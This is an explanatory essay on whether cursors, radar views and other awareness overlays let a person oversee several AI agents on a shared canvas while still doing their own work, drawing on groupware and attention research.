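# Cursors and overlays for monitoring AI agents in a shared workspace: do they leave the operator free to work?

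## Shared workspaces, awareness cues and the meaning of independent work

A shared workspace is a document, canvas, chart, codebase or desktop in which several parties can act at the same time. Developers call the software that makes this possible groupware. The example most people know is a text editor such as Google Docs, where a coloured cursor shows each co-author where the others are typing. The cursor doesn't scroll anyone else's page or take over their keyboard, so people can loosely follow one another's work while writing their own paragraphs. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions, now work in such spaces too. An agent's operator is the person responsible for it, who usually has other work to do.

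Suppose an operator is rewriting the headline of a web page on a shared canvas. Further down the page, one agent is laying out a price table, another is replacing the icons, and a third is adjusting the margins for phones. An orange, a green and a blue cursor show where each agent is working. Human colleagues would each be responsible for their own part, but here the operator is responsible for all of the agents' work. Can the operator learn enough from the three cursors to take that responsibility and still finish the headline?

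### What people know about each other's work

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied what a cursor conveys. *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) defines workspace awareness as a person's up-to-the-moment understanding of how somebody else is interacting with the workspace. The term covers only what happens inside the workspace during the task, so it excludes whether a colleague is free to chat and whose turn it is to speak. The framework breaks this awareness down into a set of plain questions.

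| Question | About the present | About the past |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Is anyone here? Which person is it? Whose action is that? | Who was here, and when? |
| What | What are they doing, to which object, and towards what goal? | What have they been doing? |
| Where | Where are they working and looking? What can they see, and what can they change? | Where have they been? |
| How | | How did this object get into its present state? |
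| When | | When did that happen? |

A plain coloured cursor covers only a few of these cells. It shows the operator which agent it is, where it is, and roughly which object it is working on. The operator has to guess the agent's goal, and nothing in the right-hand column is available unless the software also keeps a trail or a log. This is a problem because an operator who looks up after working on a headline for ten minutes mostly needs the information in that column.

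Gutwin and Greenberg use "reach" to mean what someone can change, and they note that a person's reach sometimes exceeds their view. Reach also deserves more weight with agents than it gets with people, because an agent may be able to change the whole file, wherever its cursor is.

The framework leaves out questions about the future, on the grounds that people can perceive the present and traces of the past but can only infer what comes next. A designer also doesn't have to support every cell. If each participant always keeps to a fixed area, displaying locations is of little use, and an operator who gave every agent its own region of the canvas could probably do without most of what the cursors show.

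People get their answers from three sources. The first is the other person's body. Someone at a shared table reaches towards the scissors, and you know they are about to cut something, though they didn't mean to tell you. In the framework, this is called consequential communication, information that movements give off as a by-product of working. The second is the object. You hear the snip, or see the sheet in two halves, and know what happened even if you couldn't see the person do it. This is called feedthrough. At the Calgary air traffic control centre, where Gutwin and Greenberg observed the staff, the departures controller can't follow everything the arrivals controller does, but sees an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed" and infers the rest. The third is deliberate communication, such as pointing at the sheet and saying "cut it here".

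The framework cites two accounts of aircraft cockpits that differ on how much attention this takes. The psychologist Donald Norman describes a captain reaching across to lower the landing-gear lever, a movement so obvious that the first officer notices it without consciously attending to it. Segal, in a study of flight crews, found that pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. The two accounts can both be true, because a large movement with one known meaning takes little attention to notice, while a stream of small manipulations invites watching. Three agents working on a canvas look more like Segal's case, though pilots flying together share one task and an operator writing a headline is doing a different task from the agents.

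Computers also reduce the cues people get about each other's actions. In *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, an earlier version of the same work, Gutwin and Greenberg compare a person who picks up an object and carries it off with one who selects it and presses "delete". The first action takes longer and gives bystanders much more to notice, while the second is over before most people would have looked. This was already a problem when everyone in the workspace was human and had to move a mouse.

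### Individual work with other people around

Gutwin and Greenberg wrote about groups of two to five people doing mixed-focus work, in which people move between individual and joint activity. *Workspace Awareness for Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 1996) describes how people at a physical table glance quickly at someone else's area and add what they see to what they already know. The later framework adds a case from a financial dealing room. Dealers busy with their own trades track their neighbours closely enough to speak at the moment a colleague finishes writing a ticket or swallows a mouthful of lunch. So awareness supports individual work as well as joint work, because it lets people choose a good moment to interrupt.

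Jonathan Grudin, a computer scientist who had also worked as a product developer, approached the same mixture by looking at failed products. *Groupware and Social Dynamics* lists eight challenges for groupware developers, and the fifth concerns features that people seldom use. Organisations divide up work partly to limit communication. Even a joint paper is mostly written by people working alone, and hardly anyone will give up a favourite word processor for the occasional joint session. Group features therefore have to be "unobtrusive yet accessible". They must not get in the way of what people do more often, but people must still know about them and be able to reach them.

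Later designers have shortened this to a broader rule. In *Representing Real-Time Multi-User Collaboration in Visualizations*, Neogy, Zong and Satyanarayan (2020) state that collaborative features should not disrupt an individual's activity, and they criticise software that keeps everybody's view synchronised. Synchronisation is only mildly disruptive in a text document, but in an interactive chart one person's filter removes the data another person was studying, which makes independent exploration impossible. They instead propose what can be called a situated cursor, a mark in the viewer's own view that shows where another party is acting and leaves the view otherwise unchanged.

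The rule carries over to agents better than the reasoning behind it. Grudin based his argument on infrequent use, but an operator with three agents running may consult the cursors all day. Groupware use among people has already changed in a similar way. In *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, Duckert and Bjørn observed hybrid office work at two companies and found that groupware had become everyday infrastructure that staff took for granted. They renamed the fifth challenge "exaggerated accessibility". They read the original principle as saying that software should stay in the background while people work alone and come into focus when they need each other. That is still a sensible aim for an operator with agents, but a display in constant use has to stay in the background by some means other than being rarely opened.

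### How an agent acts, with and without a pointer

The cursors of human colleagues are trustworthy because a person at a computer mostly has to move a pointer or a text cursor to get anything done. Agents can work either through the graphical interface or through an API, a set of commands that one program offers to others. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the task of putting a one-hour meeting into Google Calendar. An agent using the graphical interface opens the page, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks the button, and an onlooker can follow every step. An agent using the API makes a single call, and the meeting appears in the calendar. In the terms of the awareness framework, the graphical route produces both movement and a changed object, while the API route produces only the changed object, which is feedthrough.

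Current agents mix these routes, and the mix matters to anyone trying to follow a cursor. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an interface that gives a model three ways to operate a computer. It can run code and command-line tools. It can use accessibility commands, which developers created for assistive technology and which address a button or field by reference, without locating it on the screen. Or it can take screenshots and send mouse and keyboard input.

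OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 998 tool calls on 28 Mac tasks that the researchers chose for requiring the graphical interface. Half of the calls were accessibility commands, 29% were shell commands, and 22% used the screenshot-and-mouse channel, including calls in which the model only viewed the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, the same model averaged about 25 tool calls per task and only about two inputs through the mouse-and-keyboard channel.

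Models differ considerably in how they control the desktop. Wang and colleagues counted calls to the two desktop channels, accessibility commands and the screen, and excluded code. GPT-5.4 used accessibility commands for 80% of these calls, Grok 4.7 for 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51%, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94%. An operator could therefore see a fairly faithful moving pointer with one model and almost none with another doing the same job.

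These runs took place on isolated machines, with no operator trying to work alongside. A vendor who wanted a visible pointer could restrict an agent to the mouse, but this would have drawbacks. When the researchers removed GPT-5.4's accessibility channel, its OSWorld score fell from 65.6% to 62.8% and each task cost more. This model could almost do without the pointer. When the researchers removed the screen channel instead, its score stayed within the normal variation between runs, though it needed about 12% more steps.

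Designers who want an agent to have a cursor often have to add one. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a shared-canvas agent for the design program Figma. It acts through 38 software operations, such as creating a rectangle, and none of them needs a pointer. The software draws a small floating character on the canvas where the agent is working, and the researchers cite Gutwin's framework as their reason. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) went further in a shared text editor. Their agent's cursor appears to travel to a phrase, highlight it letter by letter and type a replacement. Between suggestions it inches forward and jitters, as if someone were reading.

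The comparison with people first weakens here, because colleagues need their hands to work and so reveal what they are doing, whereas an agent's cursor is closer to deliberate communication. The designer decides what the cursor shows, though, and viewers are likely to read it as a by-product of real work anyway. A floating character at the spot where a rectangle appears at least shows the right place. But a command that replaces every icon in the file acts in many places at once, so no single cursor position could accurately show where the work is happening.

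### Five tests

"Free to work" is too vague to measure. For an operator, independent work consists of four things that a study could check separately, though the study would also need to address a further question.

1. Control of the view: does the operator's screen scroll, zoom, filter or change focus only when the operator makes it?
2. Safety of edits: does what the operator has written or drawn survive what the agents do?
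3. Attention: does the operator's mind stay on their own task, except when they choose to look up?
4. Direction of thought: would the operator have gone the same way without seeing the agents' work?
5. Oversight: does the operator notice what matters in the agents' work, and can they do something about it?

Oversight has to stand apart because an operator could pass the other four with the agents hidden completely. A blank display disturbs nobody.

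Control of the view is the easiest question to settle because it is mostly a property of the software that anyone can inspect. On a whole desktop, it depends on which window has keyboard focus, and agent builders handle this differently. The interface by Wang and colleagues prioritizes completing the agent's action and takes focus if necessary, whereas CUA Driver, the open-source system they compared it with, tries to send input in the background so that the user's desktop stays as it was. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) promises agents with their own cursor that run in parallel "without interfering with your own work in other apps", but that promise doesn't cover work inside a shared canvas.

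A log of changes records whether edits survive, and they don't always. When the ten professional designers in the first study by Son and colleagues edited the canvas while the agent was running, the agent sometimes misread or reverted their changes because it could not tell the designers' actions from its own. The designers then became reluctant to step in at all. Failing to protect edits can therefore also weaken oversight, since people who expect to lose their changes stop making corrections.

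Measuring how visible agents affect an operator's attention requires comparing the same person doing the same task with the agents visible and with them hidden, and recording speed, errors and how often the eyes leave the work. The evidence so far is mostly self-reported. In the study by Yin and colleagues, 48 people wrote with three versions of an AI-assisted editor. When the agent made suggestions while they were still writing, participants reported monitoring it and feeling distracted. The visible cursor helped them understand what the agent intended, but also kept them waiting to see what it would do.

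Direction of thought is the hardest of the five to assess. Participants in the same experiment felt that the agent's suggestions influenced their writing while it was still taking shape, which is fairly clear steering. Other cases are less clear. One designer in the Figma study saw the agent take the top section of a page in a certain direction and began collecting reference images in that direction for the next section. Most people would call this good coordination if it happened between colleagues, but steering would look the same from outside, and a single remark isn't enough to tell which it was. To separate the two, a study would have to compare the work of operators who saw the agents' progress with the work of operators who did not, and then ask the first group whether they wanted their work to resemble the agents'.

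Research on human oversight is useful here, though it focuses on high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when needed, which requires enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. It builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which sets four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who can only watch lacks causal power, as does someone whose stop button doesn't work. Three coloured cursors, even if well drawn, therefore give an operator some of the necessary knowledge but no causal power.

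The self-control condition is a bigger problem for the idea, because it includes being able to keep one's attention on overseeing. An operator who meets it fully has little attention left to work on a headline. Gaube and colleagues also insist that oversight is deliberate, something an organisation assigns and trains people for, rather than incidental. Workspace awareness is close to the opposite, since in Gutwin and Greenberg's account it is always secondary, picked up in passing by people who are busy with something else. Passing glances are probably enough when an agent is adjusting a web page's phone margins, but they may well not be when it has permission to publish the page. In either case, a study that measures only attention or only oversight can be misleading, because an operator can do well on one by neglecting the other. Researchers need to measure both in the same people during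 the same session.

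## How situated cursors work when the collaborators are people

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from studies of people working alongside each other. Since the 1980s, designers of shared drawing programs, editors and charts have had to decide how much of one person's activity to show on another person's screen, and a few researchers have tested the results by timing users and giving them questionnaires.

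The simplest design shows everyone the same view. Early groupware followed this rule strictly and called it WYSIWIS ("what you see is what I see"). A common view makes conversation easy because everyone who hears "this one here" sees the same objects. But when one person scrolls, zooms or filters, everyone's view changes. Neogy and colleagues object to this disruption in shared charts, and found that systems published as late as 2019 still focused on keeping all copies identical.

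Even a little synchronisation can interfere with people's work. In *Awareness and distraction in loosely-coupled collaborative brushing and linking*, Hajizadeh (2013) describes building Operam, a tool that let analysts examine business data together. Operam kept a single highlighted item for all its users, so one analyst's click replaced another's selection. Giving each person a separate colour would solve that, but we would still need to know how much of a colleague's clicking people want to see while working alone.

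### Sending the selection and leaving the view alone

Neogy and colleagues give every viewer a separate copy of the chart and send only information about selections between the copies. They built this as an add-on to Vega-Lite, a language for describing interactive charts.

1. The software on that person's computer, the client, puts the selected data into a message and sends it to a server.
2. The server, which also keeps track of who has which colour, passes the message on to all the connected clients.
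3. Each receiving client keeps the message separate from its own viewer's zoom, filters and selections, and draws a coloured mark on the chart.

The message contains data values, so the receiving chart can place the mark correctly on its own axes even if the two people have zoomed to different scales. Because the mark is an extra layer, a colleague's zooming and filtering can't change what the viewer sees. This design therefore always passes the first of the five tests for independent work, control of the view.

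The second test, safety of edits, hardly applies here. People who explore a chart change what they see but not the underlying data, so there is nothing for a colleague to overwrite. A chart is therefore an easier case than a document or a web page, and the absence of overwritten work isn't evidence that the design protects edits.

### Four ways to show a colleague

Neogy and colleagues classify the possible marks along two dimensions, which together give four designs. "Situatedness" is whether a mark appears inside or outside the viewer's chart. "Specificity" is whether the mark would work on any chart or suits only one kind of chart and interaction.

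| | Generic | Specific to the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the view | **Generic cursor:** a small, translucent coloured dot where the colleague is acting | **Specific cursor:** for example, a coloured outline of the region the colleague has selected |
| Outside the view | **Cursor legend:** a set of coloured dots beside the chart, one per colleague | **Thumbnail legend:** a miniature of each colleague's chart |

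The generic cursor most closely resembles the coloured cursor in a text editor. It shows only position, because that was the one property the researchers found meaningful across most interactions. If a colleague has dragged a rectangle over part of the data, its dot might sit at the rectangle's top left corner, and the viewer can't tell how far the rectangle extends. The dots also work poorly on a dense scatterplot, where they can cover data points or look like them.

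A specific cursor conveys more but takes more work to design, and it competes with the viewer's own selection. Several colleagues' outlines on a chart can make it awkward to draw a new one. The researchers give a subtler example in which each viewer of a stock chart picks a date, and the chart redraws every share price relative to that date. Coloured vertical lines show the dates the others have picked. A viewer who sees three such lines may lose track of which date is rescaling their own chart. The lines don't change the viewer's data, but they make it harder to read correctly, and inspecting the software wouldn't reveal this interference.

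Both kinds of in-view cursor could mislead when a colleague pans or zooms to a region outside the viewer's window. If the cursor vanishes, the colleague may seem to have left, and if it sticks to a corner of the view, they may seem to be busy there. A cursor legend avoids this by keeping everyone in a fixed place beside the chart. It also suits charts with several filter sliders, where a colleague's position is the combination of all the settings. Without a legend, the viewer would have to work out that combination from marks on each slider.

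The legend leaves the chart uncluttered, but the viewer no longer learns anything about collaborators by looking at the data. A dot in a list shows that Joel is present but little about what has caught his interest. Thumbnails restore some of that information, but they take up more of the screen than dots. They leave out titles, axes and labels so that the general shape remains readable at a small size.

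Designers can also combine these approaches. *Supporting Team-First Visual Analytics through Group Activity Representations*, by Badam, Zeng and colleagues, presents a dashboard called InsightsDrive that draws colleagues' selections as pink shadows in the charts and adds a separate awareness display outside them. This combination seems sensible for anyone whose colleagues move off screen, though it needs space both inside and outside the charts.

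### Peeking, tracking and forking

A mark on a chart often leaves the viewer with questions, so Neogy and colleagues let the viewer use the mark to look further. Suppose two analysts, Marta and Joel, share a scatterplot of 300 flats, with floor area along the bottom and rent up the side. Marta is studying the most expensive flats. Joel sets a filter that hides every flat more than ten minutes from a station, which leaves 80, and then draws a rectangle around six that are large and cheap.

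If the chart were synchronised, Joel's filter would remove 220 dots from Marta's screen. With a specific cursor, she keeps all 300 and sees an orange rectangle among them. She can tell that Joel is interested in large, cheap flats, but not that he has filtered out those far from a station. Those flats still appear on her chart, so the rectangle may enclose twenty dots, and she could easily conclude that he had chosen all twenty.

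To find out, Marta can peek at Joel's chart by holding her pointer over his cursor. Her chart then changes to match his, showing 80 dots with a rectangle around six of them. When she moves the pointer away, her own 300 dots come back.

If she wants to watch for longer, she can click on Joel's cursor to track him. Her chart then follows his continuously, as in the synchronised view, but this time she has chosen it. When Joel tightens his filter to five minutes, dots disappear from her screen too.

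While tracking, Marta notices that the large flats all seem to be in old buildings, and she sets a filter on the year of construction. This forks her chart from Joel's. The tracking stops, and her chart continues from Joel's filtered flats with her own filter added. Nothing changes on Joel's screen.

In all three cases the viewer's chart changes only when the viewer does something. But a viewer could trigger a peek by accident if their pointer crosses a colleague's cursor on the way to something else, because the cursors sit on top of the data and people also hover to inspect data points. Neogy and colleagues let designers choose another trigger, and a crowded chart would probably need one.

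Forking also affects which options people consider. Marta now starts from Joel's assumption that the flat must be near a station, and she may never go back to the other 220. She chose to start there, so it would be odd to say she has lost her independence. Still, two people who fork from each other all afternoon may consider fewer options than two who never looked at each other's work.

This source doesn't show how people fare with these designs while doing serious work of their own. Neogy and colleagues ran informal feasibility tests with members of their research group and students at their institution. The participants preferred marks directly on the chart, but these could crowd it or conflict with interactions that changed the main view. The rest of the evaluation is a gallery of examples showing that the add-on can handle histograms, scatterplots and line charts with several kinds of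 interaction. The researchers didn't time anyone's analysis, count errors, or compare people who could see the cursors with people who couldn't.

### Radar views and pairs who share a goal

The available measurements date from the 1990s. Gutwin, Roseman and Greenberg tested several awareness displays in 1996. Their evidence was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much the displays affected the group's work or the individual's, but it suggested that a miniature of the whole workspace was a useful place to show what other people were doing. *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 1998) reports a follow-up experiment on 20 pairs of people.

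Each pair built pipelines on a shared canvas by dragging sections of pipe into place and welding them together. The canvas was four times the width and height of the screen, so each person saw about a sixteenth of it at a time, but they could scroll freely. A small map in the corner showed the whole canvas. Half the pairs began with a plain map, which showed only the user's own position and updated an object after someone had finished moving it. The other half began with a radar view, which also showed the partner's pointer, the area the partner could see, and objects as they moved.

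The pairs did three tasks. In "Follow", one person had a paper plan of ten places to weld and had to get the other person to each one. In "Copy", one person had a picture of a structure, and both had to build it at opposite ends of the canvas. In "Direct", one person, who saw only the map and couldn't move around the canvas, told the other where to add six pieces. The researchers timed the pairs and counted the words they spent on giving directions or identifying pieces.

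| Task | Minutes with radar view | Minutes with plain map | Words with radar view | Words with plain map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3.2 | 4.6 | 99 | 221 |
| Copy | 3.4 | 3.1 | 129 | 73 |
| Direct | 3.2 | 4.4 | 224 | 281 |

The radar view cut the average time by about 30% in Follow and 27% in Direct, and both differences were statistically significant. For words, only the difference in Follow was significant. The Follow result for time is a little weaker than it looks because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they expected. Only the Direct difference in time would have been significant in a two-sided test at the same threshold.

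The videos explain much of the difference. With the plain map, the person holding the plan had to describe places in words, often at length and sometimes wrongly. One sent a partner to the right side of the canvas while heading left themselves. With the radar view, the partner lined up one rectangle with the other on the map and arrived at the right place. In Direct, the radar view let the person giving instructions see a wrong turn as it began and correct it at once. Pairs with the plain map tended to discover the mistake only after the partner had dropped a piece in the wrong place.

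In Copy, by contrast, the plain map was enough. The leader could show the partner which piece they meant by dragging it out and dropping it. Several leaders with the radar view described the pieces aloud anyway, which was slower. One said, "I keep forgetting that we can both see the same radar view". So extra awareness information helps when it replaces something people find hard to say and they remember to use it.

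This experiment measured only joint performance. Neither partner had any other work to finish, and the person giving instructions in Direct had nothing to look at except the map, which is close to full-time supervision. The result is good evidence that showing movement as it happens helps someone who is already watching catch another person's mistakes early, but it doesn't show the same benefit for an operator who is busy writing a headline.

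Questionnaires alone would not have shown most of this. After each task, participants rated its difficulty and the effort and concentration it took, and none of the twelve comparisons between the two maps was significant. Yet after using both, all 38 people who answered preferred the radar view overall. Gutwin and Greenberg suspect that people who had tried only one version had nothing to compare it with. Pairs who switched from the radar view to the plain map became roughly 40 seconds slower at Follow and roughly 30 seconds slower at Direct, despite their practice.

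Radar views have since become standard, so their separate effect is hard to find in newer work. In *Towards an Understanding of Distributed Asymmetric Collaborative Visualization on Problem-solving*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave pairs a shared network diagram with coloured squares above the items a partner had selected and a small map of where each person was looking. But the study compared desktop computers with virtual reality headsets, and its results don't separate out the effect of the awareness cues.

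### Groups in which everyone has a separate job

In *Peek-At-You*, Miller, Brudy and colleagues studied a task with more individual work. They first watched two groups of five office workers prepare business plans using Zoom and either Microsoft Word or Mural, an online whiteboard. Both programs let people jump to a colleague's location, and Mural also let them follow a colleague and showed a small map. Nobody used the jump or follow functions or interacted with the map. In several cases, two people searched for a picture of the same product, and one of them discovered the duplication only after returning to the shared page and seeing a picture already there.

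The researchers then added awareness features to Google Docs, with an integrated video call. An icon on each colleague's video showed which page that person was on. When someone spoke, a small notice showed the speaker's location, and hovering over it opened a live preview of the speaker's view. Anyone could also push their view onto everyone else's screen, where it stayed until the recipient dismissed it or the sender stopped sharing.

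Twenty-nine people in six groups planned a company merger twice, once with these features and once with only the video call and ordinary Google Docs. Each person had a role, so people wrote their own parts of a shared document. Writers drafted a statement for investors, marketers invented a name and a plan, and an editor checked the result.

Participants typically answered "somewhat agree" when asked whether they had a good sense of what others were doing with the added features, up from "somewhat disagree" without them. Their ratings of distraction and workload didn't differ significantly. Twenty-one people preferred the version with the features and eight preferred the plain one. Four of those eight said the quick changes on the screen distracted them, and the other four saw no need for the features.

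The study doesn't show that the added awareness came without distraction. Five people talking on a video call already distract one another, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this may have masked any distraction from the icons. The new features may also have reduced other interruptions, such as having to ask where everyone was. The study measured how people felt about the joint work, but not how fast or how well each person wrote their own part, so there's no way to tell whether the features interfered with individual work.

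In 15 minutes, the average participant peeked at a colleague's view about three times and pushed their own view less than once. People seem to have wanted short looks when they chose. Pushing is also the only feature here that fails the test of control, because it puts something on a colleague's screen uninvited. The researchers later proposed making a pushed view appear small and grow only if the recipient hovers over it. Some participants asked for a way to turn the features off, and the researchers also proposed a focus mode that hides them.

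### The viewer's own task, against the clock

Only one of these studies timed a person's own work while a colleague's activity appeared in the same view. It concerns brushing and linking, a common technique in which selecting data on one chart highlights the same data on all the others. For example, clicking "Brazil" in a chart of export destinations highlights Brazil's share of each year's total in the chart of years. Isenberg and Fisher had already used the technique to connect people in *Collaborative Brushing and Linking for Co-located Visual Analytics of Document Collections* (2009). Their tabletop program let analysts pursue their own hypotheses while staying aware of what the others had searched for and read.

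Hajizadeh wanted to know whether seeing a colleague's selections would help or hinder someone working on separate questions. The study also appeared later in a journal, as Hajizadeh, Tory and Leung (2013), *Supporting awareness through collaborative brushing and linking of tabular data*. Forty students, ten in each of four groups, used six linked bar charts to answer six questions about American export contracts, such as which countries had more short-term contracts than medium-term ones. Participants saw a 213-second recording of a colleague, so that the colleague behaved identically for everyone, but they believed that another person was working on similar questions at the same time.

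The first group saw nothing of what the colleague did. The second saw, in pale blue, the bar the colleague had selected and all the linked highlights the colleague would have seen on the other charts. The third saw only the selected bar. The fourth saw the selected bar too, but it faded over 40 seconds after the colleague moved on, so the last four or five selections were usually visible together. Hajizadeh calls this "persistent selection".

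Afterwards, participants in the last three groups learned that three of their six questions had also been on the colleague's list, and tried to identify those three. They hadn't known this quiz was coming. It is a clever measure because it tests what people picked up while concentrating on something else.

The ten people who used the fading display did better than guessing. Their test statistic was the highest possible for a group of that size, which means that each of them identified at least two of the three shared questions. Someone who picks three of the six questions at random has an even chance of doing that, so all ten would succeed by luck about once in a thousand tries. The test didn't show that either of the other two groups did better than guessing. But when Hajizadeh compared the three displays with one another, the difference fell just short of significance.

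The full display also seems to have slowed people down. Those who saw all the linked highlights took longer than those who saw only the selected bar, a statistically significant difference. They also took longer than those who saw nothing of the colleague, but that difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The two sparser displays had no detectable effect on speed compared with seeing nothing.

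The group that saw the most learned no more about the colleague than they would have by chance, and they worked more slowly. Showing less, and leaving it visible for longer, led to better awareness of the colleague and faster work. This is probably the most useful finding in the human literature for anyone designing a display to go alongside independent work. It also fits the awareness framework's point that people need to know about the past as well as the present, since a viewer who looks up after half a minute can still see where the colleague has been.

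Hajizadeh concludes that persistent selection causes "minimal interference". That may be right, but with only ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate slowdown. People with the fading display also answered somewhat fewer questions correctly than people who saw only the current selection, again with a p-value of 0.051. The thesis treats that value as a sign of interference in the speed results for the full display, so it seems fair to take it equally seriously here. However, none of the three displays made people significantly less accurate than seeing nothing at all.

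The participants' own impressions were a poor guide to the slowdown. Their ratings of distraction didn't differ reliably between the three displays, so questionnaires alone would have revealed little wrong with the full display. A few people in the slowest group even said the blue highlights hadn't distracted them, because the colour was subtle and transparent.

There were also small signs that the colleague influenced how people worked. Two participants felt an urge to speed up when they saw the colleague working, and both finished much faster than average. A third watched the colleague's method to make sure their own was right. None had been told to coordinate with anybody. This influence is harmless or even helpful when the colleague is competent, but it would also spread an incompetent colleague's methods.

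The conditions favoured the display. Both "colleagues" had the same six charts, so every selection could be shown on the viewer's screen. The viewer had only one colleague to follow, who selected one bar at a time, and sessions averaged under four minutes. The quiz tested whether participants could recognise what the colleague had been working on, which is fairly modest knowledge and doesn't show that they would notice a mistake. Participants were also not responsible for the colleague's answers and could not correct them.

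### What strengthens the individual can weaken the group's awareness

Gutwin and Greenberg (1998), in *Design for Individuals, Design for Groups*, argued that these problems come from a conflict built into shared software between giving individuals freedom and keeping the group informed. Physical limits resolve this conflict around a table, where everyone can see the whole surface, people have to move things by hand, and an object looks much the same to everybody. Software removes all of these limits, and removing each one gives individuals more freedom but the group less information.

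When people can scroll independently, they lose sight of whatever happens outside their own window. A radar view shows them some of what they miss. In earlier evaluations, one that took up about an eighth of the main view was a good use of the space. For more detail, Gutwin and Greenberg suggest an "over-the-shoulder" view, which is a reduced copy of a colleague's window, or a "cursor's-eye" view, which shows the small area around a colleague's pointer at full size. Each of these covers only one colleague, so a larger group needs several, and they all take space from the viewer's own work. The designer no longer has to choose who controls the view, but has to divide the screen between the viewer's work and their colleagues'.

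Letting people change how things look causes a different problem. Suppose one person displays a set of headings as an outline and another displays the same headings as a tree diagram. If the first person circles part of the outline with the mouse, the circle has no counterpart in the tree, and the software can show only roughly which heading that person means. Smaller differences have good solutions. If two people read the same web page in different fonts, the software can attach a colleague's pointer to the word it is on instead of its position on the screen, much as it can send data values between charts.

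Powerful commands, such as keyboard shortcuts and the "delete" key, create the hardest conflict because they save the user effort but give colleagues little to notice. Gutwin and Greenberg assume that nobody will give up shortcuts for the benefit of colleagues, so they try to restore the missing information. For example, when someone opens a menu, others might see only its outline and the item under the pointer. When someone deletes an object, it might briefly carry a label on everyone else's screen, or swell and fade away with a descending whoosh.

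These effects make actions easier to notice, but they also make it harder to concentrate on anything else. Gutwin and Greenberg therefore suggest giving each user some control over them, so that a person can in effect say "leave me alone, I'm trying to concentrate". They offer the effects as design examples and don't report an experiment on how they affect a colleague's own work. They also doubt that better technology would resolve the conflict. A table-sized screen would help people see more of the workspace, but new software would probably bring still more powerful commands. An agent that can alter a whole file in one step fits that prediction well. The animations also play after the command has taken effect, so a colleague who is responsible for the result may notice what has gone but has had no chance to object.

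## What an agent's cursor does to the operator's attention

The swelling and fading effects that Gutwin and Greenberg proposed for deleted objects rely on people noticing movement without looking for it. In the same way, an operator writing a headline can notice that an agent has started on the price table below without stopping to check. But people can't choose to notice only the movements that matter, so an agent's cursor may draw the operator's attention away from the headline many times in an afternoon, often for something they didn't need to know.

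### Movement at the edge of vision

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Ten degrees to the side, about the width of a fist at arm's length, they can make out roughly a tenth as much detail, and further out they are almost colour-blind. Their sensitivity to movement falls off much less. So an operator may well notice one of three coloured cursors moving on the far side of a large screen, but still have to look at it to find out which agent it belongs to.

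Ware, Bonner and colleagues (1992), in *Moving Icons as a Human Interrupt*, tested moving signals for uses such as announcing new mail. They asked 13 people to copy a page of text into a computer and to put the typing first. Every so often, one of two small bars at the top of the screen began to grow and shrink, and the typists pressed the escape key when they noticed it. On average they responded to the fastest movement in about 2 seconds and to the slowest, which was a sixteenth as fast, in about 5.3 seconds. How far the bar moved made no detectable difference. The longest single delay was 12 seconds for the fastest movement and 40 seconds for the slowest. Some typists tended to finish a sentence before dealing with anything else. A designer could therefore use speed to show urgency, and a slow signal would often let people reach a convenient stopping point.

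*Moticons* (Bartram, Ware and Calvert, 2003) compared movement with changes of colour and shape, which software more often uses as signals. Twelve students sat in front of a screen more than a metre wide and edited a table of digits in a small window at one side, replacing every 0 with a 1. Fifteen icons were scattered over the rest of the screen. In most trials one icon changed for five seconds, and the students pressed a key if they noticed.

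The students missed about 6% of colour changes in icons fairly near the table and about 25% in icons 40 to 52 degrees away, roughly where a second monitor might stand. They missed fewer than 2% of the moving icons at either distance. They noticed most movements in about a second, compared with 2.3 seconds for a nearby colour change and 4.6 seconds for a distant one. Changes of shape gave much the same results as changes of colour.

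A follow-up experiment used icons that already differed in both colour and shape, as they would on a real screen. The students were much worse at noticing a new colour or shape, especially at a distance, but they continued to notice movement at both distances. This is a problem for a design that relies on a coloured dot, because the operator's canvas probably already has many coloured dots.

These conditions favoured detection. The students knew that something might change and had been told to respond, so part of their attention was on the icons from the start. An operator absorbed in a headline would probably miss more. But an agent's cursor moves for much longer than five seconds, which gives the operator more time to notice it.

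### Some movements distract more than others

A signal that everyone notices can still be a bad one if it keeps people from working. In their last experiment, Bartram and colleagues had 14 students study a text, play a form of solitaire or play Tetris in the middle of an ordinary monitor, with 32 icons around the edge. Over four and a half minutes, eight of the icons moved for ten seconds each. Some moved up and jumped back, some swelled to twice their size, some blinked, and some crossed the screen. The students pressed a key when they noticed a movement, and afterwards rated how distracting each kind had been.

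Participants rated the travelling icons as by far the most distracting, followed by the swelling ones, those that moved up and down, and the blinking ones. The type of movement mattered more than its speed. Bartram and colleagues suggest that people notice a travelling object and then follow it, whereas they only have to notice an object that moves around a fixed point. The researchers recommend a slow up-and-down movement as a compromise, since people spotted it reliably and rated it among the least distracting. Slow blinking was even less distracting, but people missed it more often than any other signal.

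Unfortunately, an agent's cursor usually moves across the screen, from one paragraph to the next or from the price table to the footer, to show the operator where the agent has gone. This movement is therefore probably also the most distracting part of the design. A marker could disappear from one place and appear in another without crossing the screen, but a new object in view also attracts attention, which is how Bartram and colleagues explain the poor ratings for the swelling icons. Fading the marker in slowly might help. The display that did best in Hajizadeh's experiment with bar charts also kept its marks in place and let them fade.

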